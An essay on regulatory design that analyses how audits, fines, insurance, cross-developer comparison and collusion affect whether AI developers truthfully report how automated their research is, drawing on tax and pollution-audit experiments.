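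Suppose, as a rough illustration, that four developers file low reports each year and an audit costs $4 million. Raising p from 0.25 to 0.625 then means 1.5 more audits a year, or $6 million. A fixed term would save that $6 million, but the regulator would give up $100 million of duties on each highly automated developer, and those duties presumably prevent even greater harm. The regulator would still learn the true shares and could prepare for what they imply, but a fixed term doesn't seem worthwhile when auditors are good. The case for it is stronger when audits are weak. If auditors find shading only 40% of the time, no audit rate can deter a gain of $150 million, but auditing half the low reports deters a gain of $60 million.

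A legislature would probably want an exception for emergencies, but developers would expect the regulator to use it after an alarming report, so they would understate their automation. Exceptions that both sides agree to can also do harm. In the earlier example, every developer that reports little automation faces a $12 million examination. Once the regulator was convinced that a particular developer had little automation, both would gain by skipping the examination. But if developers expected that, posing as lightly automated would be cheaper. The Academy's survey describes Laffont and Tirole's similar result that when the two sides can renegotiate a long-term contract, the regulator does better by not becoming too well informed.

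### Thresholds set in advance

A regulator can instead publish a schedule now, for example a pause above 50% and a further $100 million of duties above 70%, and apply it to each new report. Today's report then doesn't affect next year's schedule, and the regulator can still respond as automation rises. Each year's audits only have to deter the developer from underreporting to avoid that year's duties. But the regulator has to resist moving the thresholds when the reports alarm it, and the developer knows that a high report now will make a low one later look suspicious.

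The difficulty is choosing the thresholds. Freixas and colleagues observe that a planner who expects to learn new things would have to specify in advance how every future scheme depends on what it might learn, which is burdensome. An AI regulator would have to set thresholds for a kind of research that does not exist yet. If the regulator had tied the schedule to the share of code that AI writes, the top threshold might now apply to every developer.

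### Separate bodies

A law could give the reports to a statistics office and let a different body write the rules without seeing any single developer's figures. This resembles the model of Evans, Levine and colleagues, in which a government that cannot commit to a policy can at least commit to a particular regulator for a fixed period. They found that appointing someone who cares more about the industry's profits than the government does can help, because efficient firms then expect to keep some profit after revealing that they are efficient, so they ask for less at the start. In their main simulation, the best choice of regulator closed about 15% of the gap between the government's results and what it could achieve with full information, but a regulator who was too friendly to industry made the results much worse.

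*Consumer Standards as a Strategic Device to Mitigate Ratchet Effects* (2015) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in a different model, where a regulator who cares only about consumers weakens the ratchet effect and a lenient one does not help. A government therefore cannot rely on theory to decide which kind of regulator to appoint.

Separation also works badly when there are few developers. Suppose the statistics office publishes an average share of 42% for five developers, and outsiders have a good idea that four are near 30%. They can then infer that the fifth is near 90%. A stricter office that published nothing could end up as the only part of government that knew about a dangerous situation, with no power to act on it. Evans, Levine and colleagues acknowledge that independence can also move the commitment problem without solving it, because the government must now keep its promise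 not to interfere with the office.

### Rules that expire

Expiry limits how much a truthful report can cost later. If a high report brought $100 million of extra duties every year forever, they would be worth $900 million today, and no audit rate in the running example could deter shading. If the duties lapsed after one year, the audit rate needed to deter shading, p, would be 0.625 as before. If they lapsed after two, it would be 0.96, and if they lapsed after three, no audit rate would be enough. A long-lasting duty therefore needs either much larger penalties or some way to keep it from depending on one old report.

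The drawback of expiry is that safeguards lapse on a date chosen in advance, when the developer's research is probably more automated than it was at the start. The legislature can renew them, but if it always does, developers will treat them as permanent. A narrower rule would keep the safeguards in place and make the reports expire instead, so that the regulator could not use a figure more than a year old against the developer that filed it. A developer would still have reason to doubt that the regulator's staff would disregard the figure.

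## Penalties limited by what a firm can lose

A truthful report can bring duties that last for years, so the regulator may need a very large penalty to make honesty the developer's best choice. But the law may cap fines, and a firm cannot pay more than it owns. A legislature can raise its cap, though this has no effect on a developer that could not have paid the old maximum.

### A ceiling in the law

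Suppose the law caps the fine for a false report at $1 million. A developer caught shading must also go through the $60 million pause it tried to avoid, so F is $61 million. With q = 0.8, the truth-telling condition becomes p × $48.8 million ≥ $60 million, which requires p to be at least 1.23, but a probability can't exceed 1. Even if the regulator audited every low report, the developer would gain $11.2 million on average by shading.

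The delayed pause deters less than its cost suggests because an honest report would also have led to a pause, so only the fine adds to the developer's loss when it is caught. With a $1 million fine, even auditors who never missed a false figure would have to check 98% of low reports to deter false ones. With p at 0.25 and q at 0.8, the fine deters false reports only when the duty costs the developer $250,000 or less.

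The table gives the smallest fine that deters shading when the developer must also go through the delayed pause and auditors find 80% of false figures.

| Audit probability (p) | Smallest fine for a $60 million pause | Fine as a multiple of the pause's cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $15 million | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | $90 million | 1.5 |
| 0.25 | $240 million | 4 |
| 0.1 | $690 million | 11.5 |

The last column holds whatever the pause costs. If the law set the fine at four times what the developer saved, auditing one time in four would be enough whether the pause cost $60 million or $600 million. But the regulator would have to prove in court what the pause would have cost.

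A developer may also lose business if it is exposed. If its customers withdrew $100 million of work, F would be $161 million and p could fall to 0.47. But people who buy a coding tool may not care how the seller classified its compute.

### Firms that cannot pay

The owners of a limited-liability company lose at most what they invested, so nobody can collect more than the company owns. Economists call a firm judgment-proof if it cannot pay in full what it owes for the harm it causes. Shavell (1986) explained in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000. Such a party takes on too many risky activities and carries them out too carelessly. In one of Shavell's examples, an electric utility builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses because it has only $100 million to lose.

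How much care the firm takes also depends on the liability rule. Suppose a developer owns $5 billion and has a 1% chance each year of causing a $20 billion accident, and that $40 million a year of safety work would halve that chance. The work is worth doing because it prevents $100 million of expected harm a year. Under strict liability, the developer pays for any harm it causes, up to what it owns. The work would save it only $25 million a year, so it skips the work. Under a negligence rule, the developer pays only if it failed to take proper care. Doing the work would then remove its entire expected loss of $50 million a year, so it does the work. A developer with $3 billion would skip the work under either rule.

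F also cannot exceed what the developer owns. If the developer in the running example has only $150 million, the regulator must audit half of all low reports. If it has $75 million, the regulator must audit every one, and below that no audit rate is enough. If it has less than the $60 million cost of the pause, an honest report is certain to ruin it, while a false one ruins it only if auditors find out.

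In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan distinguish defendants who escape detection from those who cannot pay, whom earlier writers had treated as one group. A larger fine makes up for weak detection only if the developer has assets left to lose. Once a disaster has bankrupted the developer, a fine for a false report costs it nothing more, so the regulator has to find false reports while the developer is still solvent.

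### A developer with $17 billion a quarter

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing described in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). At that rate, the $240 million fine in the table is less than a day and a half of revenue. A real pause would probably cost a company of this size far more than $60 million. But even if it cost $1 billion, a fine four times as large would be under 3% of the $146.6 billion that Anthropic had in cash, short-term investments and available credit.

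Not all of that money is available to pay penalties. The company has committed to spend about $895.4 billion, six times its liquidity, mostly on compute and infrastructure. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that some of the company's agreements require minimum payments regardless of demand, and that missing certain obligations could trigger defaults under others. Lenders might also be slow to extend credit after an accident.

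Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement that its insurance did not fully cover (Sellers 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). It could probably survive a much larger liability. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, tested AI companies against a sudden liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. This liability would be about 14% of Anthropic's liquidity.

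*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) classes losses above $50 billion as all but uninsurable in private markets, and estimates the direct health-related losses from COVID-19 at over $10 trillion in the United States alone. If an AI-assisted attack caused that much harm and a court held Anthropic responsible, the company's liquidity would cover about 1.5% of the losses.

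Anthropic therefore could not pay the full damages from the worst accidents, but it could pay any plausible reporting fine. If fines were too small to make such a developer report honestly, the cause would be a low legal cap, which a legislature can raise.

Trout doubts that judgment-proofness is the main problem even for accidents. The simple model counts only what a firm owns today and leaves out its future profits and anything its leaders value besides money. Trout expects that the chief executives of OpenAI and xAI would not behave much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash. This is an intuition, not a finding, but it is relevant to reports as well. A company with a valuable future can lose more than what it owns today, but it may also gain more by hiding its automation if a pause would let a rival get ahead.

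### Smaller and loss-making developers

Trout's mid-2025 survey of the industry's finances found that a $20 billion liability would hardly threaten Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon, but would plausibly bankrupt many startups. Cohere's annualised revenue was then about $100 million and Mistral's about $30 million, so a penalty F of $300 million would have equalled about three years of revenue for Cohere and ten for Mistral.

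Most of such companies' assets are also hard to seize. They are algorithms, brands and the knowledge of staff, who can leave for a competitor because California does not enforce non-compete clauses. These assets lose value just when creditors need to sell them.

A loss-making developer depends on its investors, who may put in more money after a penalty or may try to sell their stakes. OpenAI lost about $5 billion in 2024, by one estimate Trout cites, yet investors valued it at $300 billion a few months later. Trout thought OpenAI might raise the money to pay a $20 billion liability, or might collapse if its backers tried to sell. A regulator cannot tell in advance how investors will react, so it cannot know how much a large fine would deter the developer.

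For a small startup, the pause may be a bigger threat than the fine, because ten weeks without progress could end its chances of raising more money. The regulator can make honest reporting less harmful to small developers by examining them faster or at public expense. It should not exempt them, since a developer with thirty employees and thousands of AI agents may have automated more of its research than a much larger one. A large company might also move its most automated research into a subsidiary with few assets. For that kind of problem, Shavell proposes making related parties, such as a parent company, liable as well.

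### Substitutes for larger fines

**Fines scaled to revenue** grow with the developer. A fine of 1.4% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue would be about $240 million, enough to deter shading in the running example with a one-in-four chance of an audit. But revenue is a poor measure of what a developer gains by shading. A company that sells nothing while its AI agents do research would pay nothing. A minimum fine would close that gap if the company could pay it. The same percentage could also ruin a company with large sales and thin profits.

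**Personal certification** can deter false reports with fewer audits, because the person who signs the report gets only a small part of what the company gains. Suppose an executive would earn an extra $2 million if the company avoided the pause, and would lose $20 million in pay and future earnings if auditors found the report false. With q at 0.8, auditing one report in eight is enough to deter the executive, compared with one in four for the company. The executive would still face this loss if the company went bankrupt.

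The company can undo a financial penalty on an executive by promising to make up the loss, and it has up to $60 million to gain by doing so. Insurance for directors and officers may have a similar effect where it covers such claims. The company cannot serve an executive's prison sentence, which is why Shavell suggests that criminal liability can deter people whose assets alone would not. Shavell cautions that such sanctions are costly for society to impose. They also usually require proof that the person knew the figure was false, which again gives executives a reason not to find out. A duty to make reasonable checks before signing would help, but it could lead cautious executives to report too high a figure.

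A bond secures payment of the penalty in advance. The developer deposits $240 million before it may run research agents at scale, and forfeits the money if auditors find its report false. If it could have earned 5% a year on the money, the bond costs it $12 million a year. One objection, from Shavell's analysis of minimum asset requirements, is that they shut out firms that could pay for the harm they are likely to cause but not for the worst harm they might cause. For example, a chemical plant with expected losses of $100,000 might need $2 million in assets to open.

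Compulsory insurance requires less money up front. In Shavell's model, firms forced to buy full cover take proper care if insurers can see how careful they are and adjust the premium. If insurers cannot see this, the firms take no care, because the insurer pays for the harm. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell 2005) makes the same distinction. Insurance should therefore cover compensation for accident victims but not the penalty for a false report, which would deter nobody if an insurer paid it.

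Insurers would have their own reason to check how much of a developer's research AI does, which would give the regulator a second set of auditors. A developer that misled its insurer could lose its cover. However, if the required cover rose with the reported level of automation, higher premiums would give developers another reason to underreport. According to Harvard College (2026), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil wants insurance requirements to rise with a model's dangerous capabilities, which outsiders can test to some extent.

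The insurance market may be too small. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* repeats a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had only about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, although Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) says the figures are disputed. OpenAI has discussed setting up a captive, an insurer owned by the company it insures, according to Carrier Management (2025). A captive funded only by its parent adds no outside money, and Trout would not let such an arrangement satisfy an insurance mandate.

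Trout and colleagues suggest a mutual, in which AI developers would insure one another, and point to American nuclear power. In that industry, insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of an accident, the industry together covers about the next $13 billion, and the government covers the rest. Members of a mutual would have reason to check each other's safety, but competitors may be unwilling to share their research records. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) adds that a legal cap on accident damages need not weaken deterrence if the cap is well above what a developer could pay and the developer must insure up to it.

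**Punitive damages for near misses** would charge a developer for catastrophic risk while it can still pay. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) argues that courts should add the expected cost of a catastrophe to the damages for smaller accidents, because nobody could compensate the victims of the catastrophe itself. Suppose a practice has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, and causes a minor accident every two years on average. The expected catastrophic loss is $100 million a year, so each minor accident should cost the developer an extra $200 million. A large developer could pay that, and would have the same reason to be careful as if it could pay the full $1 trillion.

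A court has to estimate the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened, and a tenfold error in the probability changes the award tenfold. Developers might also learn to prevent minor accidents without making catastrophes less likely. Weil acknowledges this danger in a discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, an online summary of the proposal. Weil's answer is to give the most weight to the kinds of accident that developers can reduce only by also reducing the larger risk. Trout and colleagues report that scholars disagree about punitive damages, and that some would limit them to make AI easier to insure.

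The proposal has another drawback for a regulator that relies on reports. Every sabotage attempt a developer records could become evidence for a $200 million award, which gives the developer a strong reason to look for fewer of them. Trout and colleagues describe evidence of this in cyber insurance, where firms bury investigation findings to avoid creating proof of negligence. A law could bar plaintiffs from using incident reports in court, but that would make their cases harder to prove.

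**Stopping the use of a model** is a penalty that does not depend on what the developer owns. A sales ban would cost Anthropic about $185 million a day at its third-quarter rate. But it would also hurt customers who did nothing wrong, and a long ban could push a company with large fixed payments into default. The regulator will be reluctant to impose one, and developers will know it. If a month's ban would cost a developer $5.7 billion, but developers expect the regulator to impose it on only 1 in 100 of those it catches, the ban adds $57 million to the expected loss. The regulator then has to audit 64% of low reports in the running example. A one-day ban that it always imposes adds $185 million and lowers the share it has to audit to 31%.

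A government can also use this power for other purposes. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that President Trump said in February that he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after a dispute over military uses. The Department of War also designated the company a national security risk. A district court ruled in August that the government's actions were retaliatory, but a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September. A developer that expects a regulator to use its powers this way may be less willing to trust it with accurate figures.

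An order that stops only a developer's internal research agents would be a better penalty for a false automation report. It would do customers little harm in the short run, so a regulator could more credibly threaten it, and it would affect a startup with no revenue as much as a company with billions. It need not put the developer out of business either. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?* that Anthropic delayed training its next model in November. But to confirm that the agents had stopped, inspectors would need the same compute records that the developer had misreported.

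## Comparing developers with one another

A regulator that can't easily check one developer's records can still look at what similar developers report. Economists call this yardstick competition. *A Theory of Yardstick Competition* (Shleifer, 1985) proposed it for local monopolies such as water companies. If the regulator sets each company's price at that company's own cost, a company that saves $2 a unit has to cut its price by $2, so it has no reason to save. Shleifer's scheme instead bases each company's price on the costs of identical companies. If the others' cost is $10 a unit, a company that cuts its own from $10 to $8 keeps the $2 difference, and one that lets its cost rise to $12 loses $2 a unit. The scheme also works for companies that differ, as long as the regulator can see how.

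Shleifer compared yardstick competition to the way Medicare, the American public health insurer for older people, pays hospitals according to the patient's diagnosis group. Dijkstra, Haan and Mulder (2015), in *Design of Yardstick Competition and Consumer Prices*, list other uses, including British water, Dutch energy grids, Japanese railways and Norwegian buses. Efficiency improved or prices fell in several cases, but others were less successful.

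In Shleifer's model, the regulator can observe costs, and the problem is waste rather than lying. But separating a company's terms from its own figure also removes the gain from a false report. Suppose three AI developers have true automated shares of 70%, 65% and 60%, and each pays $1 million in duties for every percentage point in the average of the other two reports. The third developer pays $67.5 million whatever it reports. Reporting 30% would save it nothing and cut each competitor's bill by $15 million, so even rare audits would be enough to make reporting truthfully its better choice.

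A developer's bill then no longer rises with its own risk. If the third developer raised its true share from 60% to 90%, it would pay nothing extra. The scheme is meant to work this way for a water company, which should keep what it saves, but a safety regulator wants a developer that automates more to take more precautions. The third developer could also falsely report 90%, which would add $15 million to each competitor's bill. For automation, the comparison is therefore more useful for choosing whom to audit than for setting duties.

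### Finding the outlier

In the running example, a report above 50% triggers a pause that costs the developer $60 million, a developer caught shading its report loses $300 million, and audits find 80% of false reports. Suppose the regulator can afford only one audit every two years on average. Once the reports are in, a public draw with even odds decides whether it audits anyone that year. If so, it audits the developer whose report is furthest below the average of the other two, provided the gap is more than 10 percentage points. Otherwise it picks a developer at random.

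If only the third developer shades, the reports are 70%, 65% and 30%. The third is 37.5 points below the others' average, so it has a 50% chance of an audit and an expected loss of $120 million, twice what it would gain by shading. Either of the others would also stand out if it shaded alone. A regulator that audited only reports of 50% or less would have picked the same developer, so the comparison adds little here. It adds more when duties rise with every percentage point reported, because then any report might be shaded and the regulator can't use a threshold to choose which ones to audit.

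Now suppose all three developers understate their figures by 30 points and report 40%, 35% and 30%. The lowest report is still only 7.5 points below the average of the other two, as it would be if everyone were honest. The regulator therefore picks at random, and each developer has a one-in-six chance of an audit. Each expects to lose $40 million by understating, which is less than the $60 million a pause would cost. The comparison misses the understatement because it measures only differences between reports.

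As with the fixed audit budget earlier, honesty by all and shading by all are both stable. One honest developer would be enough to disrupt the shading. If the third reported its true 60%, the second would be 15 points below the others' average and face a 50% chance of an audit. But honesty would leave the third $20 million worse off.

An outlier may also be honest. A 37.5-point gap is more suspicious if developers' true shares differ little. If true shares follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, an honest developer would fall that far below the average of two others about once in 900 cases. With a standard deviation of 30 points, this would happen about 15% of the time. A regulator with reports from half a dozen companies cannot estimate the spread well, and there are good reasons to think it is large.

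Developers' figures are hard to compare partly because developers do different research in different ways and define research differently. If agents use 70% of the compute in a developer's capabilities research but only 10% in its safety research, and safety research takes a fifth of all research compute, agents' overall share is 70% or 58% depending on whether safety research counts. Chan, Padarath and colleagues warn that comparing or adding up companies' figures could mislead without standard ways of measuring them. Shleifer's adjustment for visible differences doesn't help much with so few companies, because any six of them differ in enough ways to explain away almost any outlier.

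Some metrics suit comparison better than others. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that standard tax definitions of research spending could make capital share comparable across companies. When more expensive chips raise every developer's capital share, the regulator can look for a developer whose share rose much more than the others'. Outside organisations can estimate headcount from LinkedIn and some compute spending from public sources. These estimates are rough, but developers cannot skew them simply by reporting a different number.

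### Bets on a competitor's report

In principle a regulator can gain much more from comparisons. Cremer and McLean (1988), in *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions*, studied auctions in which bidders know something about each other that the seller does not. They worked out when a well-designed auction earns the seller as much as knowing what every bidder was willing to pay, so that the bidders keep no information rent. Laffont and Martimort (1998), in *Mechanism Design with Collusion and Correlation*, explain that the method uses one party's report as a signal about the other and makes payments depend on both.

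Suppose two developers are each either heavily or lightly automated. The chance that one is heavily automated is 80% if the other is heavily automated and 20% if the other is lightly automated. The regulator has no auditors, but it makes any developer that reports "light" take a bet. The developer pays $80 million if the other reports "heavy" and receives $20 million if the other reports "light".

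An honest, lightly automated developer has a 20% chance of paying $80 million and an 80% chance of receiving $20 million, so it breaks even on average. A heavily automated developer that lies expects to pay $64 million and receive $4 million, and this $60 million loss cancels what it saves by avoiding the pause. With slightly larger stakes, it would lose money by lying. The regulator gets truthful reports without audits, and its payments to honest developers average zero.

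| Chance that the other is heavily automated, if this one is | The same chance, if this one is not | Pays if the other reports "heavy" | Receives if the other reports "light" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | $80 million | $20 million |
| 60% | 40% | $180 million | $120 million |
| 51% | 49% | $1.53 billion | $1.47 billion |

The table shows that a tiny correlation is enough in theory, but the bets become so large that the result is hard to use. Few developers could pay $1.53 billion, and an honest one would have to pay it 49% of the time. *Extraction of the surplus in standard auctions* (2003) reports that Robert had already shown the result fails when bidders can lose only a limited amount or dislike risk. The paper adds that it also fails whenever payments depend on the bids alone, as they do in the most popular auctions.

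The regulator also has to know the odds. Suppose it sets the bet for 80% and 20% when the true figures are 60% and 40%. A heavily automated developer then gains $20 million on average by lying, and an honest, lightly automated one loses $20 million. Worse, the bet works only because the two kinds of developer expect different things of their competitor. If a lightly automated developer has read the same news as a heavily automated one and also thinks its competitor is probably heavily automated, no bet can tell the two apart. Heifetz and Neeman (2006) found in *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design* that full extraction depends on special assumptions about such beliefs. *Mechanism Design with Private Communication* observes that agents in real organisations rarely get contracts that depend so much on what their peers claim.

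### Shading together

The bet can also reward false reports. If both developers are heavily automated and both report "light", each avoids the pause and collects $20 million. They don't need to agree to do this, because a developer that expects the other to report "light" does best by reporting the same. Laffont and Martimort point out that a scheme that leaves the parties nothing gives them a reason to coordinate against it. If they can coordinate, the large rewards and penalties stop working, and the principal has to leave some of them an information rent. A weak correlation between the parties' private information then helps the principal very little.

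It is less clear how much comparison helps when firms are nearly identical. In Laffont and Martimort's model, the principal does almost as well as with full information, because honest reports rarely disagree and it can respond drastically when they do. In Tangerås (2002), *Collusion-proof yardstick competition*, the benefit of comparison vanishes as firms' private information becomes almost the same. One difference is that Tangerås's firms agree to collude before they learn their own situations, while Laffont and Martimort's agree afterwards and still hide their situations from each other. AI developers are probably closer to Laffont and Martimort's firms, since each knows roughly how automated its research is but can only guess about its competitors.

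Tangerås also found that collusion harms society only if firms can commit to paying each other. Cash payments between AI companies would be hard to hide, though one company could hide a favour to another in the price of a compute contract. But Tangerås's model doesn't include repeated reports, and firms that deal with each other repeatedly can reward and punish each other without payments.

Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, calculate when firms can keep prices high without an explicit agreement. A firm that undercuts the others takes the whole market once, and then everyone's profits disappear. With n equal firms, keeping the high price is at least as profitable as undercutting if the discount factor is at least 1 − 1/n, which is 0.5 for two firms and 0.67 for three. At a discount factor of 0.9 a year, up to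 ten firms could keep prices high if they reacted to each other yearly, and up to 38 if they reacted quarterly. Quarterly reports keep a regulator better informed, but they also let developers react to each other sooner.

An agreement among developers to underreport automation may be more stable than a price cartel. A firm that breaks a price cartel wins customers at once, whereas a developer that reports honestly triggers a pause on its own work. Honesty would benefit it only if it valued the harm to its competitors more than it minded its own pause. However, Ivaldi and colleagues conclude that collusion is harder in innovative markets and among firms with different costs, and AI has a lot of innovation and large cost differences between firms. A developer that publishes a high automation figure to attract investors also makes it awkward for the others to report low figures to the regulator.

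Laboratory evidence suggests that players can tacitly collude against a yardstick, at least in pairs. *Collusion under Yardstick Competition* (Potters, Rockenbach and colleagues, 2004) reports an experiment in which 29 pairs of Dutch students ran local monopolies for 50 rounds. In 16 pairs, each player's price was capped at the other's cost. In the other 13, it was capped at the average of both costs. In theory the first rule is better because players can't affect their own caps, and it should produce 100% of the possible benefit to society, against 91% for the second. In the experiment it produced 76%, against 88% for the second. Under the first rule, 56% of pairs colluded perfectly in more than half the rounds, compared with less than 20% under the second.

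Potters and colleagues suggest that signals may be clearer under the first rule, because a player who keeps costs high when those costs affect only the other player's cap is plainly offering to cooperate. In the AI example where duties depend on the other two reports, a low report would be the same kind of signal, because it helps only competitors. The Dutch energy regulator expected such a yardstick to remove suppliers' individual reasons for manipulation, but acknowledged that "as a group, the suppliers still have incentives for manipulation or misuse".

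By contrast, in the 2015 experiment by Dijkstra, Haan and Mulder, prices were lowest when each firm's price depended only on the others' costs. Collusion was a greater risk under that rule, but the stronger incentive to cut costs outweighed it. In both their theory and their experiment, the worst choice was to set everyone's price by the single most efficient firm, since no firm then gains by breaking an agreement to collude. For AI, that would correspond to setting every developer's duties by the lowest share that any of them reports.

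Dijkstra, Haan and Mulder (2017) found in *Industry structure and collusion with uniform yardstick competition* that when the yardstick is the average of all firms, adding more firms of equal size can make collusion easier, while differences in size make it harder. All of these experiments show that people learn to cooperate against a yardstick, but because the regulator can see the costs, they don't show how often companies would file false figures together.

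Developers could also all report lower figures without lying. If an industry body wrote a standard that counted every job an agent runs as "experiments" rather than "internal use of models", the share each company reported for internal use would fall. Developers can't be compared without common definitions, so it matters a good deal who writes them.

### Industry aggregates

Chan, Padarath and colleagues recommend that governments develop systems for confidential reporting, possibly in the form of industry-wide aggregates. Aggregates make some figures less sensitive, since a company that is behind its competitors may not want to reveal that.

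Basing duties on the average of developers' reports also weakens each developer's reason to underreport. Suppose three developers each face duties that cost $1 million per point of their average report. A developer that hides 30 points lowers the average by 10 and saves $10 million, so auditing one report in 24 is enough to deter it. If its duties depended only on its own report, it would save $30 million, and the regulator would have to audit one in eight. But if all three hide 30 points, the average falls by 30 and each still saves $30 million.

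A regulator that sees only the average of developers' reports cannot tell which developer to audit, or whether one is far ahead of the rest. Reports of 70%, 65% and 30% average 55%, and so do three reports of 55%. The median would be a better benchmark than the average, because a single false report of 30% leaves it at 65% in the first example, though neither is reliable if every developer underreports.

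The body that compiles the aggregate could see the individual reports, make the comparison itself and pass the auditors only a name. It would still have to decide how much to publish, because openness helps colluding developers as well as the public. Ivaldi and colleagues list market transparency among the conditions that make collusion easier. If the three developers had agreed to report 40%, 35% and 30%, a published average of 35% would confirm to each that the others had kept to the agreement. If the first had instead reported its true 70%, the average would be 45%, and the other two would know that someone had broken the agreement. With only three companies, each of those two could identify which one it was, provided it knew that the other had kept to the agreement.

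## Experiments on audits, auditors and disclosure

In the models, a developer weighs what it gains by shading its report against p × q × F, where p is the chance of an audit, q is the chance that the audit finds the shading, and F is the loss that follows. There appear to be no experiments on AI developers' reports. But researchers have randomly assigned audits to taxpayers and factories, and have studied nondisclosure and the ratchet effect in laboratory experiments with volunteers.

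### Figures that someone else also reports

Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, studied a representative sample of more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. Tax officers thoroughly audited a random half and did not audit the other half. The next year, randomly chosen people in both halves received letters threatening an audit. Because the audits were assigned at random, the results measure evasion among ordinary taxpayers, not only among those who looked suspicious.

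The 2010 working paper *Unwilling or unable to cheat?* found that Danes hid 0.3% of the income that a third party, such as an employer, also reported to the tax authority, and 37% of the income that only they reported. About 95% of all income had a third-party report. These figures imply that Danes hid roughly 2% of their income overall, and that nearly nine-tenths of the hidden money was in the 5% that nobody else reported.

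A third-party report brings q close to 1 without anyone visiting the taxpayer, because a false wage figure will not match the employer's. However, the experiment randomised audits, not third-party reporting. People who run their own businesses report most of their own income, and they may differ from employees in other ways that affect evasion. The 37% may also be too low, because it leaves out any evasion the auditors could not find.

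Kleven and colleagues found that people declared more self-reported income after an audit or a threatening letter. Letters that stated a higher audit probability had a larger effect, as the condition p × q × F ≥ G implies. But Telle (2012), in *Monitoring and enforcement of environmental regulations*, points out that the letters had surprisingly small effects even though they announced audit probabilities of 50% and 100%, far above the usual rate. A past audit raised reported income by only about 1%, probably in part because most taxpayers had little self-reported income to correct.

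### Who chooses and pays the auditor

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential must have an outside auditor measure their emissions three times a year and report to the state regulator. Until 2009, every factory chose and paid its own auditor. The rules allowed the regulator to strike off an auditor who filed false reports. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change this arrangement for two years at about half of 473 plants, chosen at random.

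Under the new arrangement, the researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and a central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900. Engineering colleges that never audited these plants made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter about $700.

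Under the old system, plants paid about $480 on average for an audit. Most were textile plants, where a proper audit cost roughly $800. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the readings. Auditors reported airborne particle levels between 75% and 100% of the legal limit at 73% of plants, a range that shows compliance without looking too good. When the colleges repeated the measurements, they found only 19% of plants in that range and 59% over the limit, compared with 7% over the limit in the auditors' reports.

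| | Plant chose and paid the auditor | Assigned, centrally paid and rechecked |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the limit, according to the repeat measurements | 56% | 62% |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |

The table covers all the air and water pollutants in the comparison, and its last row shows that false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Some false reporting remained. For airborne particles, the assigned auditors still placed 39% of plants just under the limit, while the colleges found only 14% there.

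Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, nine in the first year and fifteen in the second. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant when working under the new rules, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

These results give a rough idea of how much such a reform could raise q. Under the old system, 44% of readings were actually over the limit and auditors hid 29 of those 44 percentage points, so they revealed about a third of the violations. Under the new system, they revealed about six in seven. In the running example, where a developer gains $60 million by shading and loses $300 million if caught, raising q from 0.35 to 0.86 would cut the minimum audit probability from 0.57 to 0.23.

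More honest reports also led to less pollution. About six months after the last audits, Duflo and colleagues measured emissions at all the plants they could reach. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants with the new audits than in the comparison group. Water pollution accounted for most of the fall, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group affect the estimate, which drops to between 0.11 and 0.14 if their readings are capped. Those readings were probably genuine, though, because the plants had long records of violations.

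The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be chance. The reductions came from the dirtiest plants, probably because the regulator was hardest on them. When its own inspectors found a plant at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the electricity in over 70% of cases. When a plant was over the limit by less than 50%, it did so in under 10%. Plants cleaned up where an honest report was likely to lead to a penalty, so accurate figures on research automation may not change a developer's behaviour much if no duty follows from them.

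Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. The bonus for accuracy may have helped, since the pollution that assigned auditors reported rose by 0.26 standard deviations just when it began, but the timing of the bonus was not random. Higher pay alone would probably have achieved little. Doing the work properly added about $520 to an auditor's costs, while the new fee was only about $420 above the old price, and an auditor who expected no checks could have kept the extra money without doing the extra work. Rechecks alone might also have failed, because a lenient auditor would still have attracted more customers.

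The reform did not persuade more plants to file audit reports. About 30% filed none in each year, even though the regulator could close them for it, and the researchers suspect that under the old system the dirtiest plants were especially likely not to file. The experiment lasted only two years, and the colleges might eventually have started colluding with the auditors they checked. Tentative estimates put the reform's cost at about $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300, but the cost estimate is incomplete.

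### Announced audits and warnings

Telle's small experiment with Norway's environmental agency compared firms' self-audits with official inspections. The agency randomly assigned firms to treatments, and the firms did not know they were in an experiment. Inspectors who visited in person found more violations than firms reported in their self-audits.

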